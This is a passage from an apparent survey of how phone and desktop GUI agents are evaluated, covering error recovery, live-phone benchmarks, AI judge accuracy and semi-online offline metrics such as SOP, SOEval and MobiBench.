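Offline tests don't show agents the results of their own mistakes, so an agent has nothing to notice or undo. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave agents mistakes to recover from, although on desktop computers instead of phones. They replayed part of a failed attempt, including the mistake that caused it to fail, and then had another agent take over either immediately after the mistake or one, three or five steps later. The test has 1,216 cases.

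| Model | Completed, starting right after the mistake | Completed, starting five steps later | Recognised the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

Recovery became harder for every model the longer an error went uncorrected. Bu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the computer's state moves further from the goal and the history misleads the agent. Mistakes in planning or in judging progress were harder to overcome than simple errors such as a misplaced click.

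The recognition rate may understate how often agents notice a problem, because it depends on what they write immediately after taking over. GUI-Owl-7B rarely mentioned the mistake but still completed more than a quarter of the tasks when it took over right away.

#### BacktrackAgent

*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent that checks the result of each action before continuing. A simple rule checks whether the action was possible and whether the screen changed. A trained model then evaluates whether the new screen helps with the task. If either check fails, the agent returns to the previous screen and another model generates a new action.

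The researchers tested it on recorded data rather than a live phone. However, their main dataset, Mobile3M, is a map built by exploring 49 apps, so they could look up the screen that a wrong action leads to, which an ordinary recording doesn't include.

The checks detected 43.58% of wrong actions, and 75.12% of the actions they flagged were wrong. Correcting them proved harder. Per 1,000 actions, the results were roughly as follows:

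- 195 actions were wrong. The checks caught 85 of them, and the agent corrected 24.
- 805 actions were correct. The checks flagged 28 of them, and the agent replaced eight with wrong ones.

The net gain was 16 correct actions per 1,000. Wu and colleagues report that the agent corrected 38.93% of flagged actions, but this figure seems to include correct actions that were flagged by mistake and stayed correct. The agent fixed 28% of the wrong actions it flagged, or 12% of all wrong actions. "Wrong" here means different from the reference action, so some of the wrong actions may have been valid alternatives.

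Although the gain per step was small, backtracking raised the share of tasks in which the agent reached the demonstration's final screen from 48.46% to 54.11%, a gain of 5.65 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of 7.59 points is relative to an earlier agent, ReachAgent, so it also reflects differences other than backtracking.

In another version, the checks used the old screenshot with the action drawn on it, such as a red box around the tapped button, instead of the screen that followed. The gain was then only 0.70 points. The agent needed to see the result of its action, which most offline tests cannot show.

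The gain could be smaller on a live phone because some actions there can't be undone, whereas on a stored map the agent can always return to an earlier screen.

### Failures that are not the agent's fault

Live tests also record failures that have little to do with the agent's decisions. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) uses an AI model to separate several causes:

- The agent chose a bad plan or could not find the right element on the screen.
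- The harness failed, for instance because it could not read the model's output or a request timed out.
- The app crashed, a permission was missing, the network went down or the checking code rejected a correct result.

The AI model rates how much each cause contributed to a failure and must cite steps or screenshots as evidence. When it rates the checking code as a cause, the researchers treat this as a hypothesis and rely on a separate audit.

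*MobileWeave* (2026) instead assigns each failed run to the one error that decided the outcome. An AI agent running GPT-6 Astra read the failed runs of Qwen3-VL-8B and of MobileWeave-8B, a model trained on automatically generated tasks. On AndroidWorld, MobileWeave-8B failed 97 of 232 runs, compared with 122 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and had fewer failures in every category that occurred.

Giving each run one label makes models easy to compare, but it works poorly when a failure has more than one cause. In the cinema example, the app moved the item, and the model was too slow to tap it before it moved. Either a faster model or a harness that rechecked the screen just before tapping could have avoided the error.

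The harness also determines what the agent can do. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26% of the iOSWorld tasks from screenshots alone and 52% when also given the list of screen elements and extra commands, including one for opening apps. Jang and colleagues examined 26 tasks that it completed only with this help. In about 70% of them, its screenshot-only attempt had run into trouble on the home screen or when switching apps, which the app-opening command avoids.

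Faults in the tests themselves can be common enough to matter:

- In GraceBench, 78 runs ended in an error and ten did not start properly. The researchers repeated these 88 runs, which make up 2.4% of the total.
- Before releasing iOSWorld, its developers had to correct 44 of 175 candidate tasks, some of which involved flights that did not exist or requirements that no agent could meet.
- AndroidDaily's AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 111 of 879 runs. It accepted 86 failures and rejected 25 successes, which would raise the measured completion rate from 24% to 31%.

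### The diagnostic case for step tests

A final result does not show which skill an agent lacks. An agent that enters the wrong price in a note may have misread the price, failed to save it or lost it when summarising earlier steps. Liu and colleagues therefore also scored these skills separately on 6,479 recorded steps, giving each model the recorded history and screen.

The table compares the 235B model with an 8B model before and after training on similar recordings. Memory timing is an F1 score for whether the model saves, updates or deletes a fact at the same steps as the reference. The next row is the model's accuracy in choosing a span of several steps to summarise.

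| | 8B before training | 8B after training | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recorded steps** | | | |
| Screen actions matched | 29.2% | 36.3% | 33.9% |
| Memory timing | 19.9% | 48.0% | 34.3% |
| Span to summarise | 45.2% | 58.9% | 56.7% |
| Correct output format | 94.9% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| **Live completion** | | | |
| MemGUI-Bench, first attempt | 9.4% | 23.4% | 37.5% |
| MobileWorld | 9.4% | 17.9% | 29.1% |

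In the recorded scores, training improved the timing of memory actions by 28 points but screen actions by only seven, a difference that the live results alone do not show. This fits the live results on MemGUI-Bench, where completion rose by about 19 points on medium and hard tasks and six points on easy ones, since longer tasks depend more on memory. The comparison is not exact, because the untrained model's live scores come from a standard prompt and its recorded scores from the new one.

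The recorded scores put the two stronger agents in the wrong order. The trained 8B model does better than the 235B model on all four recorded measures but completes far fewer tasks in both live tests.

This is partly because the reference actions come from successful runs by the same 235B model, limited to steps that an AI evaluator judged reasonable. When the researchers ran that model again on the recorded steps, its screen actions matched its earlier ones only 33.9% of the time. Many of the mismatches were probably valid alternatives. The 8B model had trained on other recordings from the 235B model, so it had learned to imitate the choices that the test counts as correct.

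The recorded memory score also doesn't measure the consequences of forgetting, because if the model fails to save a price at one step, the history at the next step contains it anyway.

Live experiments can isolate skills too, by adding one component at a time. On the 40-task subset, the 235B model completed 5.0% of tasks on the first attempt with a standard prompt. This rose to 17.5% with saved facts, 22.5% with summaries, 25.0% with screen descriptions and 40.0% with all three. These results measure the effect on task completion directly, but each version needs its own live runs. With 40 tasks, the difference between 17.5% and 25.0% is only three tasks. The recorded test measures all the skills in one pass over thousands of steps.

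## Completion rates on real phones and commercial apps

*UItron* tested agents both offline and live on nearly the same tasks in popular Chinese apps, which allows an unusually close comparison of the two scores. The offline test used 109 recorded tasks with a total of 545 steps. The live test ran on physical Android phones controlled over a network and used only 86 of the tasks, because problems with automatic login in some apps prevented the others from being completed.

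| Agent | Step accuracy | Full-match rate | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 75.1% | 22.4% | – |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 80.5% | 32.8% | – |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

All three agents with a live score had completion rates about four to ten percentage points above the share of tasks they fully matched offline, but 30 to 39 points below their step accuracies. The full-match score therefore seems to underrate these agents, while step accuracy seems to overrate them.

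The recorded tasks average five steps, so the power rule predicts full-match rates of 28%, 39% and 42% for these three agents. The actual full-match rates are slightly higher, and the completion rates are higher still. The paper attributes the higher completion rates to live agents' ability to explore and recover from errors. The numbers fit this explanation, but the comparison has other weaknesses.

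The recorded and live task sets differ. UI-TARS-1.5-7B fully matched about 32 of the 109 recorded tasks. If all of those were among the 86 tasks also used in the live test, its full-match rate on the 86 would be 37%, almost the same as its completion rate. That is an extreme case, but the paper gives no offline scores for the 86 tasks alone. The number of recorded tasks is also in some doubt, because none of the five full-match rates corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 109, while all of them do out of 116.

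The models may differ too. According to the paper, the offline tests used UItron and the live tests used UItron-RL, a version with further reinforcement learning. Only UI-TARS-1.5-7B is clearly the same model in both. Finally, GPT-4o judged whether the live attempts succeeded, and its mistakes could account for much of the gap.

### Longer tasks and less familiar apps

Two larger tests on physical phones have no matching offline scores, but they cover more kinds of tasks and give more detail about how the researchers measured completion.

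| | *UItron* | *MobileBench-OL* | Sui and colleagues (AndroidDaily) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live tasks | 86 | 1,080 | 350 |
| Apps | Popular Chinese apps | 80 Chinese apps | 94 commercial apps |
| Accounts | Not specified | Logged-in, verified accounts | Dedicated research accounts |
| Step limit | Not specified | Three times the human's steps | 60 steps or 40 minutes |
| Attempts per task | Not specified | One | One |
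| Judge | GPT-4o | Rules about screen elements and actions | AI model with written guidelines |

*MobileBench-OL* reports that SPA-Bench, an earlier live test from 2024 with 340 tasks, relied on simulated phones and could not support apps that needed a login or a lot of memory.

*MobileBench-OL* divides its tasks into five groups. The table shows the completion rates of five of the 12 agents. Mobile-Agent-V2 and M3A both use GPT-4o, and Mobile-Agent-V2 gives it separate roles for planning, acting and checking.

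| Type of task | Tasks | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-7B | Mobile-Agent-V2 | M3A | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular apps | 310 | 61.0% | 46.8% | 46.5% | 40.7% | 31.6% |
| Less common apps | 340 | 41.8% | 32.9% | 33.5% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| At least 20 steps | 60 | 15.0% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Exploration needed | 60 | 38.3% | 23.3% | 41.7% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Popular apps, with disturbances | 310 | 56.8% | 41.0% | 37.4% | 16.5% | 31.0% |

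The first and last groups contain the same tasks, so the benchmark has 770 different tasks.

Tasks average 5.6 steps in popular apps and 5.4 in less common ones, so the lower completion rates in less common apps probably reflect unfamiliar screens and functions more than task length.

Length matters in the third group, whose tasks average 22.7 steps, about four times the first group's 5.6. If UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the same 61% chance of success on each stretch of 5.6 steps, it would complete about 13% of the long tasks (0.61^4.05), close to the actual 15%. The same calculation gives 4% for Mobile-Agent-V2 and 3% for M3A, compared with an actual 3% for both. With only 60 long tasks, this is weak support for the power rule, but it suggests that the rule can be useful when it starts from live completion rates instead of step accuracy.

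In the exploration tasks, agents look for functions that are hard to find, such as customer service or a sleep timer several menus down. According to the paper's text, UI-TARS-1.5-7B leads in all five groups, but in the paper's results Mobile-Agent-V2 completed two more exploration tasks than UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

The benchmark is easier than ordinary use in one respect. Most agents could not reliably open the right app, so the researchers started every task on the app's home page. An agent that had to open the app first could complete fewer tasks.

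#### Repeated attempts

Testing an agent once per task also doesn't show how much its results vary. UI-TARS-7B completed 46.8% of the popular-app tasks on the first attempt and 69.4% at least once in five attempts. The figures for UI-TARS-1.5-7B were 61.0% and 73.9%, so its lead was 14 points on the first attempt but less than five points when each agent had five attempts.

These figures show what an agent can sometimes do, but a user who asks it to send a message needs it to succeed on the first attempt. Retrying may be unsafe if that attempt sent the message to the wrong person.

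The same experiment gives Qwen2.5-VL a first-attempt rate of 17.1%, although the main results give 31.6%. The paper does not explain the difference.

### Random disturbances

To test recovery, *MobileBench-OL* adds a disturbance with a 20% probability at each step. There are four kinds:

- The phone carries out an action twice.
- The phone does not carry out the action.
- The agent sees a loading screen and should wait.
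- The agent sees a pop-up and must close it to continue.

The loading screens and pop-ups are prepared images that temporarily hide the phone's real screen from the agent. This makes the test easier to control, but the researchers chose the 20% rate, and it is not an estimate of how often such problems occur.

The disturbances affected some agents much more than others. M3A's completion rate fell from 40.7% to 16.5%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell by less than one point. M3A went from nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to more than 14 points behind. A ranking of agents tested without interruptions may therefore not hold on a phone that has them frequently.

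Pop-ups were the most disruptive on average, with a mean completion rate of 22% across six agents, compared with at least 33% for each of the other three disturbances. Three of the six agents, however, did slightly worse with another disturbance than with pop-ups. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed about 60% of tasks with each of the other disturbances, almost the same as without any, but only 42% with pop-ups. Mobile-Agent-V2 fell to 16% with pop-ups and M3A to 4%. An agent has to recognise the pop-up and hit a small close button before any of its other actions can take effect.

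### Resetting phones and accounts

On a physical phone with real accounts, one agent's changes may still be there when the next agent starts. If the first agent turns on a setting, for instance, the second may find the task already done.

*MobileBench-OL* uses an agent to undo the changes that tasks make. For the task "turn on senior mode" in the shopping app Pinduoduo, the agent receives detailed instructions for turning the mode off, including where to find each button. Some resets, such as clearing an app's search history, serve several tasks. The agent carries out 255 resets after each full round of tests.

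When people checked these resets, 92% to 97% had worked, depending on the group of tasks, so about 14 failed per round. Because the resets happen at the end of a round, they also cannot stop one task from affecting another within that round.

Some changes, such as marking all messages as read, cannot be undone. For these tasks, the benchmark also accepts evidence that the goal is already met. A daily sign-in task, for example, counts as complete if the agent either presses the sign-in button or reaches a page that shows "Signed in today". This is fair to later agents, which no longer have a button to press, but it makes their task easier than the first agent's.

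MobileWorld-Real, the physical-phone benchmark in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, avoids this problem by leaving out tasks that depend on a particular past order, shopping cart or bank card. This makes the results more repeatable but excludes common requests such as returning a recent purchase. Sui and colleagues prepare accounts and content before each session, and a person watches for problems such as the screen turning off.

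Even a perfect reset would not keep a commercial app the same. *APPSim-Bench* lists personalised content, advertisements, network conditions and changes to online services as sources of variation, and avoids them by using simulated apps. *MobileBench-OL* instead publishes the version of every app it used. Two months after building the benchmark, its developers repeated their tests with the latest versions, and agents' results changed by no more than 5%. That is small compared with the gap between strong and weak agents, but enough to reorder agents with similar scores.

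### Judging success from the screen

A judge that sees only the screens often needs more than the final one, because an agent may have chosen the wrong item or skipped a required comparison several steps earlier. *ProBench* (2025) similarly distinguishes tasks that depend on the final state from tasks that depend on the process. The best agents tested completed fewer than half of its more than 200 tasks.

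#### Rules

*MobileBench-OL* judges success with rules about screen elements and actions. To change a profile picture to a random one, for example, the agent must tap the avatar button and then "Shuffle", but it can reach them by any route. It must also declare the task complete before it runs out of steps.

People checked the rule-based judgements of all 1,080 of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's attempts and disagreed with 27. The rules had counted five failures as successes and 22 successes as failures, so the measured completion rate was 49.9% instead of 51.5%.

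The rules may be less accurate for other agents. The researchers wrote them by studying successful attempts, some of which came from UI-TARS-1.5, and revised them when they found mistakes. Another agent might find a valid route that neither the annotators nor UI-TARS-1.5 had taken, and the rules would reject it, much as an offline test rejects a valid alternative action.

#### An AI judge

AndroidDaily's tasks are more open-ended. A user might ask for somewhere to take the children at the weekend, and the agent's answer is hard to check with fixed rules. Sui and colleagues therefore wrote guidelines for each task that state what the agent must do, how good its answer must be and what it must not do.

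The GRADE judge uses Gemini 3 Pro. It first goes through the attempt step by step and collects evidence, including details that appear only briefly, such as a price. It then compares the evidence with the guidelines. In a check of 879 attempts against labels that people had reviewed three times, this second stage reduced the number of failed attempts it accepted from 106 to 86.

Gemini 3 Flash completed the most tasks on AndroidDaily, at 62.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 58.6%. With 350 tasks, this difference could be due to chance. The gap was wider on tasks involving several apps, where Gemini 3 Flash completed 59.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 41.9%. UI-TARS-1.5 was the best specialised agent, at 42.3% overall.

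GRADE agreed with the human labels 87.37% of the time. Judging by that figure alone, its measured completion rate could be anywhere from 12.6 points too high, if every error were an accepted failure, to 12.6 points too low, if every error were a rejected success.

The effect depends on how often the judge makes each kind of error. Let p be the true completion rate, t the share of successes that the judge accepts and f the share of failures that it accepts. Then:

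Measured completion rate = tp + f(1 − p)

In the check, GRADE accepted 188 of 213 successes (t = 88%) and 86 of 666 failures (f = 13%). At these rates, an agent that truly completes 10% of tasks would score about 20%, and one that completes 80% would score about 73%. The judge would make the gap between weak and strong agents look smaller by overrating the weak ones and underrating the strong ones.

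The formula gives a true rate of about 65% for Gemini 3 Flash, whose measured rate is 62.0%. But it assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every agent, which is evidently false. The weakest agent, MAI-UI-8B, has a measured rate of 9.7%, which would be impossible if the judge accepted 13% of its failures. A reliable correction would need separate human labels for each agent.

The choice of model for the judge also matters. Sui and colleagues tried five models as the judge, with the same guidelines and procedure. People had judged 24.2% of the 879 attempts successful.

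| Model in the judge | Agreement with people | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Measured completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.4% | 86 | 25 | 31.2% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 84.2% | 121 | 18 | 35.9% |
| Seed1.8 | 83.7% | 105 | 38 | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.5% | 151 | 20 | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 279 | 23 | 53.4% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, the measured completion rate is more than twice the true one. Most of the failed runs that were marked as complete involved a small visual error that the judge missed, such as the wrong item or an unmet condition. The agent may have made the error because it missed the same detail, so a judge based on the same model could be more likely to miss it than a different model would be. Gemini 3 Pro is both the judge and one of the agents in AndroidDaily, but the published error counts combine all agents, so they can't be used to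 check whether it missed more of its own errors.

GPT-4o's errors as a judge in AndroidDaily also cast doubt on the live scores in *UItron*. Suppose UI-TARS-1.5-7B truly completed 29.3% of the live tasks, the same as its full-match rate. If GPT-4o recognised successes as often as it did in AndroidDaily, accepting 18% of failures would be enough to produce the reported 38.9%. In AndroidDaily it accepted 42%. The judging procedures and tasks differ, so this does not show that the live score is too high, but judge error alone could explain why it exceeds the full-match rate.

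Human judges make similar mistakes. Sui and colleagues asked five non-experts to judge 100 visually ambiguous attempts. Each agreed with the expert labels on 49% to 60% of the attempts without the guidelines and 56% to 67% with them. GRADE agreed on 72% to 73%. These cases were deliberately difficult, but they show that human judgment does not guarantee an accurate completion rate.

### More recent rates above 90%

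The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, from July 2026, gives much higher results on physical phones. The table compares them with results on MobileWorld, which uses a resettable Android environment.

| Model | MobileWorld | MobileWorld-Real | AndroidDaily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent 27B | 82.1% | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2% | 88.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 85.4% | 92.6% |
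| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% | 84.7% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1% | 86.2% | 93.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.6% | 62.6% | 67.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 43.9% | 32.4% | 60.9% |

Newer models probably account for much of the improvement on AndroidDaily since the 62.0% that Sui and colleagues reported. But Sui and colleagues also reported a completion rate of 21.6% for a version of GUI-Owl-1.5-32B that reasons before acting, compared with 60.9% here for a version that doesn't. Such a large difference between related models suggests that the harness, the judge or the tasks also changed.

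Six of the seven models in the table scored higher on MobileWorld-Real than on MobileWorld. MobileWorld concentrates on long tasks that span several apps, while the tests on physical phones include more everyday requests, so the higher scores do not show that physical phones are easier to operate. Researchers would need to run the same tasks in both settings to measure the effect of the phone itself.

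MobileWorld-Real also differs in excluding failures outside the agent's control, such as an expired login or a network failure, from its completion rate. A majority vote among five AI judgements determines whether an attempt passed, failed or hit one of these environment errors. If 80 of 100 attempts succeed, ten fail and ten hit environment errors, the reported rate is 80/90, or 89%, although the user would get the desired result only 80% of the time.

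Excluding these errors makes sense for comparing models, since a model should not lose points because a server is down. The 80% figure is more relevant for estimating how often an assistant would work in practice. The judge's labels matched experts' labels in 92.8% of 666 attempts.

Qwen-UI-Agent's score on MobileWorld-Real warrants some caution because its developers also created the benchmark and trained the model on the same system of more than 100 physical phones that the benchmark uses. They kept the benchmark's tasks out of the training data, but the model could still have become familiar with the apps and how the system works.

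### iPhones

There is far less evidence about iPhones, and the main results come from virtual devices. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of agents run at Apple on virtual iPhones in the cloud. One of the tests, UINavBench, has 116 tasks in 36 real iPhone apps filled with user data. One AI model judges whether the agent succeeded, and another answers as the user when the agent asks about a preference.

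| Agent | UINavBench | iOSWorld | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4% | 39.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.4% | 12.9% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6% | 19.5% | 49.1% |
| Apple's 8B agent, trained on recordings | 16.7% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Apple's 8B agent, after live practice | 32.4% | 2.3% | 32.8% |

The UINavBench percentages correspond to 102 tasks, so the researchers seem to have left some tasks out. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about nine percentage points for a rate near 30%.

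All three general-purpose models did much better on AndroidWorld than on real iPhone apps. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because large public datasets cover Android but not iPhones. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the gap does not measure the effect of the operating system alone.

The Apple agent has one model that plans each step and another that finds the right place on the screen. The second model is more than 90% accurate on recorded screenshots, but the whole agent completed 16.7% of UINavBench tasks when its planner was trained only on recordings. Training the planner through live practice nearly doubled that rate, with no change to the second model.

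Practice on real apps had mixed results on iOSWorld, which uses imitation apps. The score of the version in the table fell from 4.5% to 2.3%, but another version, which practised for as long with a different training method, reached 9.8%. The agent sometimes searched for an imitation app by name, found the real app with the same name and tried to install it from the App Store, which is reasonable on a real phone but fails in this test. Most iOSWorld tasks also require more apps or more personal information than the agent's training tasks did.

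The best published iOSWorld result, 52% of tasks completed, relied on a list of screen elements that an ordinary assistant may not have. Jang and colleagues obtained the list through Apple's developer tools, which require a Mac. With screenshots alone, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 28.6% of tasks. GPT-5.4 Mini judged these results and agreed with people on 89% of 128 attempts.

### Research agents and released assistants

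These figures come from models running in harnesses that researchers built or adapted, often with accounts and app content prepared in advance. None of them is a completion rate for a phone assistant released to the public.

A released assistant could do better or worse with the same model, because it might connect directly to some apps instead of using the screen, or be barred from others. It may also stop for confirmation before a payment or hand control back to the user at a login page. The completion rate then depends on whether the evaluator counts a task as complete when the user had to do part of it.

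## Recorded tests designed to predict live completion

Live tests are slow, and their results depend on the phone, the accounts and the judge. Some researchers have therefore changed recorded tests so that their scores better predict live completion. One approach, semi-online evaluation, keeps the agent's own earlier outputs in its history. Another accepts more than one route through a task. Tests that join recorded screens into a graph can do both.

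### Keeping the agent's own outputs

Two tests, SOP and SOEval, replace some or all of the demonstrator's recorded actions (the reference history) with the agent's own outputs.

Lu and colleagues run SOP, short for Semi-Online Performance, on the AndroidControl recordings. Each task proceeds as follows:

1. The agent sees the instruction and the first recorded screen, then writes its reasoning and an action.
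2. If the action matches the reference action, the agent's reasoning and action go into its history, and it sees the next recorded screen.
3. At the first mismatch, the task ends.

Let tᵢ be the number of steps in task i, and sᵢ the number that the agent matches before the task ends. With N tasks:

Progress = (1/N) Σ sᵢ/tᵢ

SOP score = (progress + full-match rate) / 2

SOEval is part of GUIEvalKit, a testing toolkit by Qu and colleagues. When the agent's action matches the reference action, SOEval adds the agent's output to the history. When it doesn't match, SOEval adds the reference action instead, leaves out the agent's reasoning for that step, and continues with the next recorded screen. Its main score is step accuracy over the whole recording.

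In this invented example, a user asks for a dentist appointment on Friday, and the agent makes one error, at step three.

| Recorded step | Agent's action | SOP | SOEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the Calendar app | Same action | Keeps the agent's output | Keeps the agent's output |
| 2. Tap Friday | Same action | Keeps the agent's output | Keeps the agent's output |
| 3. Tap the plus button | Taps the search icon | Ends the task | Uses the reference action |
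| 4. Type "Dentist" | Same action | Not tested | Keeps the agent's output |
| 5. Tap Save | Same action | Not tested | – |

SOP gives 40% for progress (two of five steps) and zero for the full match, so the combined score is 20%. SOEval gives 80%. An ordinary offline test would also give 80%, unless the different history changed one of the agent's answers.

SOP's result depends on where the error occurs. An error at step one would reduce progress to zero, while an error at step five would leave it at 80%. This scoring makes sense if an agent never recovers from a mistake, but on a live phone the agent could close the search page and carry on.

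Both tests count a valid alternative action as an error, which lowers an SOP score more than it lowers ordinary step accuracy. In the earlier alarm example, Agent A forgets to save the alarm but matches the first four steps, so its SOP score is 40%. Agent B would set the alarm, but its SOP score is zero because its first action differs from the demonstrator's.

#### How much the history matters

SOEval's history usually raises step accuracy only a little. Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct gained 3.7 points on average across five recorded datasets, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained almost nothing.

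In a separate experiment, Qu and colleagues replaced different shares of the reference history with GUI-Owl-7B's own successful outputs. The model matched more reference actions as the share rose, and recent outputs helped more than older ones. But SOEval mainly helped on steps where the model's answers had been inconsistent, and made the model somewhat less reliable on steps where it had usually matched the reference action before.

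In both tests, the history keeps only the agent's correct outputs. When the agent makes a mistake, SOEval replaces it with a correct action, and SOP stops. A live agent's history also contains its mistakes, so neither test can measure how an agent copes with a history of its own errors.

Both tests take little work to set up because they use existing recordings and need no new labels. Their main practical drawback is that the steps of a task must run in order, since each history depends on the agent's previous answers. An ordinary offline test with a fixed reference history can run all the steps at once.

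### SOP and SOEval compared with AndroidWorld

Both teams checked their scores against completion rates on AndroidWorld. The reported results favour SOP by a wide margin, but the two comparisons differ in several ways.

| | SOP | SOEval |
|---|---|---|
| R² with AndroidWorld | 0.934 | 0.624 |
| R² for ordinary step accuracy | 0.470 | 0.482 |
| Recorded data | AndroidControl | Average of five datasets |
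| Score | Progress and full matches | Step accuracy |
| Agents in the comparison | Not listed in the text | Six |
| Includes the developers' own model | Apparently yes | No |
| Fit behind the R² | Straight line | Straight line, although the graph shows curves |

#### SOP

Lu and colleagues report both an SOP score and an AndroidWorld completion rate for 11 agents, counting different versions of one model separately. A straight line fitted to all 11 has an R² of 0.57, so the reported 0.934 must come from a different selection. Much of the difference is due to Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has almost the same SOP score as AgentCPM-GUI-8B (14.0% and 13.9%) but completes almost twice as many live tasks (31.5% and 16.4%). Without Qwen2.5-VL-32B, R² rises to 0.70.

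Comparing SOP with step accuracy is fairer when both scores come from the same agents. For the six agents listed earlier from Lu and colleagues, R² is 0.73 for SOP and 0.54 for step accuracy. But the training of one of them, UI-S1-7B, resembles the SOP test, and without it the figures are 0.56 and 0.50. Five agents are too few to show that such a small difference is real.

SOP corrects step accuracy's misleading ranking of AgentCPM-GUI-8B, scoring it well below UI-S1-7B (13.9% against 24.4%). But like step accuracy, SOP scores offline reinforcement learning above supervised fine-tuning (14.4% against 13.2%), while their order on AndroidWorld is reversed.

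In a larger comparison, Lu and colleagues trained 30 versions of their model with different amounts of data and different ways of continuing after a mismatch. Across these versions, the SOP score and completion rate have an R² of 0.76. SOP could therefore help a developer choose between versions of one model, at least when the training resembles the test. It is less dependable for small differences. Two versions with the same SOP score, 22.3%, completed 30.0% and 24.0% of live tasks, although chance could explain a gap of that size.

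#### SOEval

Qu and colleagues publish the data for all six models they compare, and they made none of those models, so their result is easier to check. But six models are too few to estimate SOEval's correlation precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.98.

SOEval's apparent advantage over ordinary step accuracy comes from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, by far the weakest of the six in live tests. Under SOEval, its accuracy is 0.75 points lower, while that of the other five is 0.7 to 3.1 points higher. As a result, Qwen2.5-VL-3B falls behind Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, the only change in the ranking. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ordinary step accuracy predicts live completion slightly better than SOEval does, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.65.

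SOEval also reports progress through each task, which has an R² of 0.538 with AndroidWorld. If this counts the steps before the first mismatch, as SOP's progress does, it is nearly an independent test of SOP, because both methods give the agent the same history up to that point, and the result is much weaker than 0.934.

Qu and colleagues describe SOEval as a step-level approximation, not a substitute for live evaluation. The evidence for SOP supports a similar interpretation. Keeping the agent's own outputs is sensible, but neither comparison shows that it reliably improves predictions for unrelated agents.

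### Accepting several actions at each step

*MobiBench* lists in advance all the actions it accepts as valid at each step. It has 508 tasks in 66 apps, with 12,339 valid actions across 4,173 recorded screens, an average of 2.95 per step. An agent passes a step if it chooses any action listed for it, and completes a task if it passes every step.

Its developers took the recordings from four existing sources, including AndroidWorld, and used each original route as the default. Two AI models proposed other actions that could advance the task. The project's 27 annotators, who were not experts, then added missing actions and removed wrong ones. Three people checked each step independently, and a majority vote settled the final list.

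After the agent chooses any valid action, the test shows the next screen on the default route and records the default action in the history. For example, if the default route reaches a hotel through a menu, an agent that uses the search bar gets credit, but the history shows that it opened the menu. This lets the test accept other valid actions at each step without recordings of the screens they lead to. However, replacing the agent's action in the history can make the agent's earlier reasoning inconsistent with what it sees.

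#### Agreement with human judges

The developers compared four ways of scoring the M3A agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on the same 105 AndroidWorld tasks. The results are averages over three runs. The table groups tasks by the number of elements on their screens into simple (up to 25), moderate (26 to 40) and complex (more than 40).

| Scoring method | All 105 tasks | Simple (43) | Moderate (46) | Complex (16) |
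|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging live attempts | 32.3% | 46.5% | 24.4% | 17.4% |
| AndroidWorld's live checks | 30.6% | 44.6% | 23.2% | 14.6% |
| Recorded test, several valid actions | 34.0% | 41.9% | 21.7% | 47.9% |
| Recorded test, one reference action | 16.2% | 20.9% | 6.5% | 29.2% |

Accepting several actions removed most of the overall underestimate. The paper reports 94.72% agreement with human judges, but this figure seems to measure how close the two average rates are, not how often the methods agree on a task. The human rate is 32.27% and *MobiBench*'s is 33.97%. The difference of 1.70 points is 5.3% of the human rate, and subtracting that from 100% gives the reported agreement. Two methods could therefore score 100% while passing entirely different tasks.

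Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel out in the averages. *MobiBench* gives slightly low rates for simple and moderate screens, but almost three times the human rate for complex ones. Its developers explain that annotators tend to record the shortest route. If an agent chooses a valid but longer route, the test puts it back on the short one at the next step, so the agent never has to complete the longer route.

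This may not be the whole explanation, because the test with one reference action also gives a higher rate than the human judges for complex screens, even though it doesn't credit agents for starting on a longer route. Only 16 tasks involved complex screens, so chance could have contributed to that difference.

The validation used only one agent, so it does not show whether *MobiBench* ranks different agents correctly. The test does separate some models more clearly than one that accepts a single reference action per step. In each model's best set-up, GPT-4.1 completed 42.7% of tasks and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 32.7%, a gap of ten points. With one reference action per step, the rates were 27.4% and 23.0%, a gap of four points.

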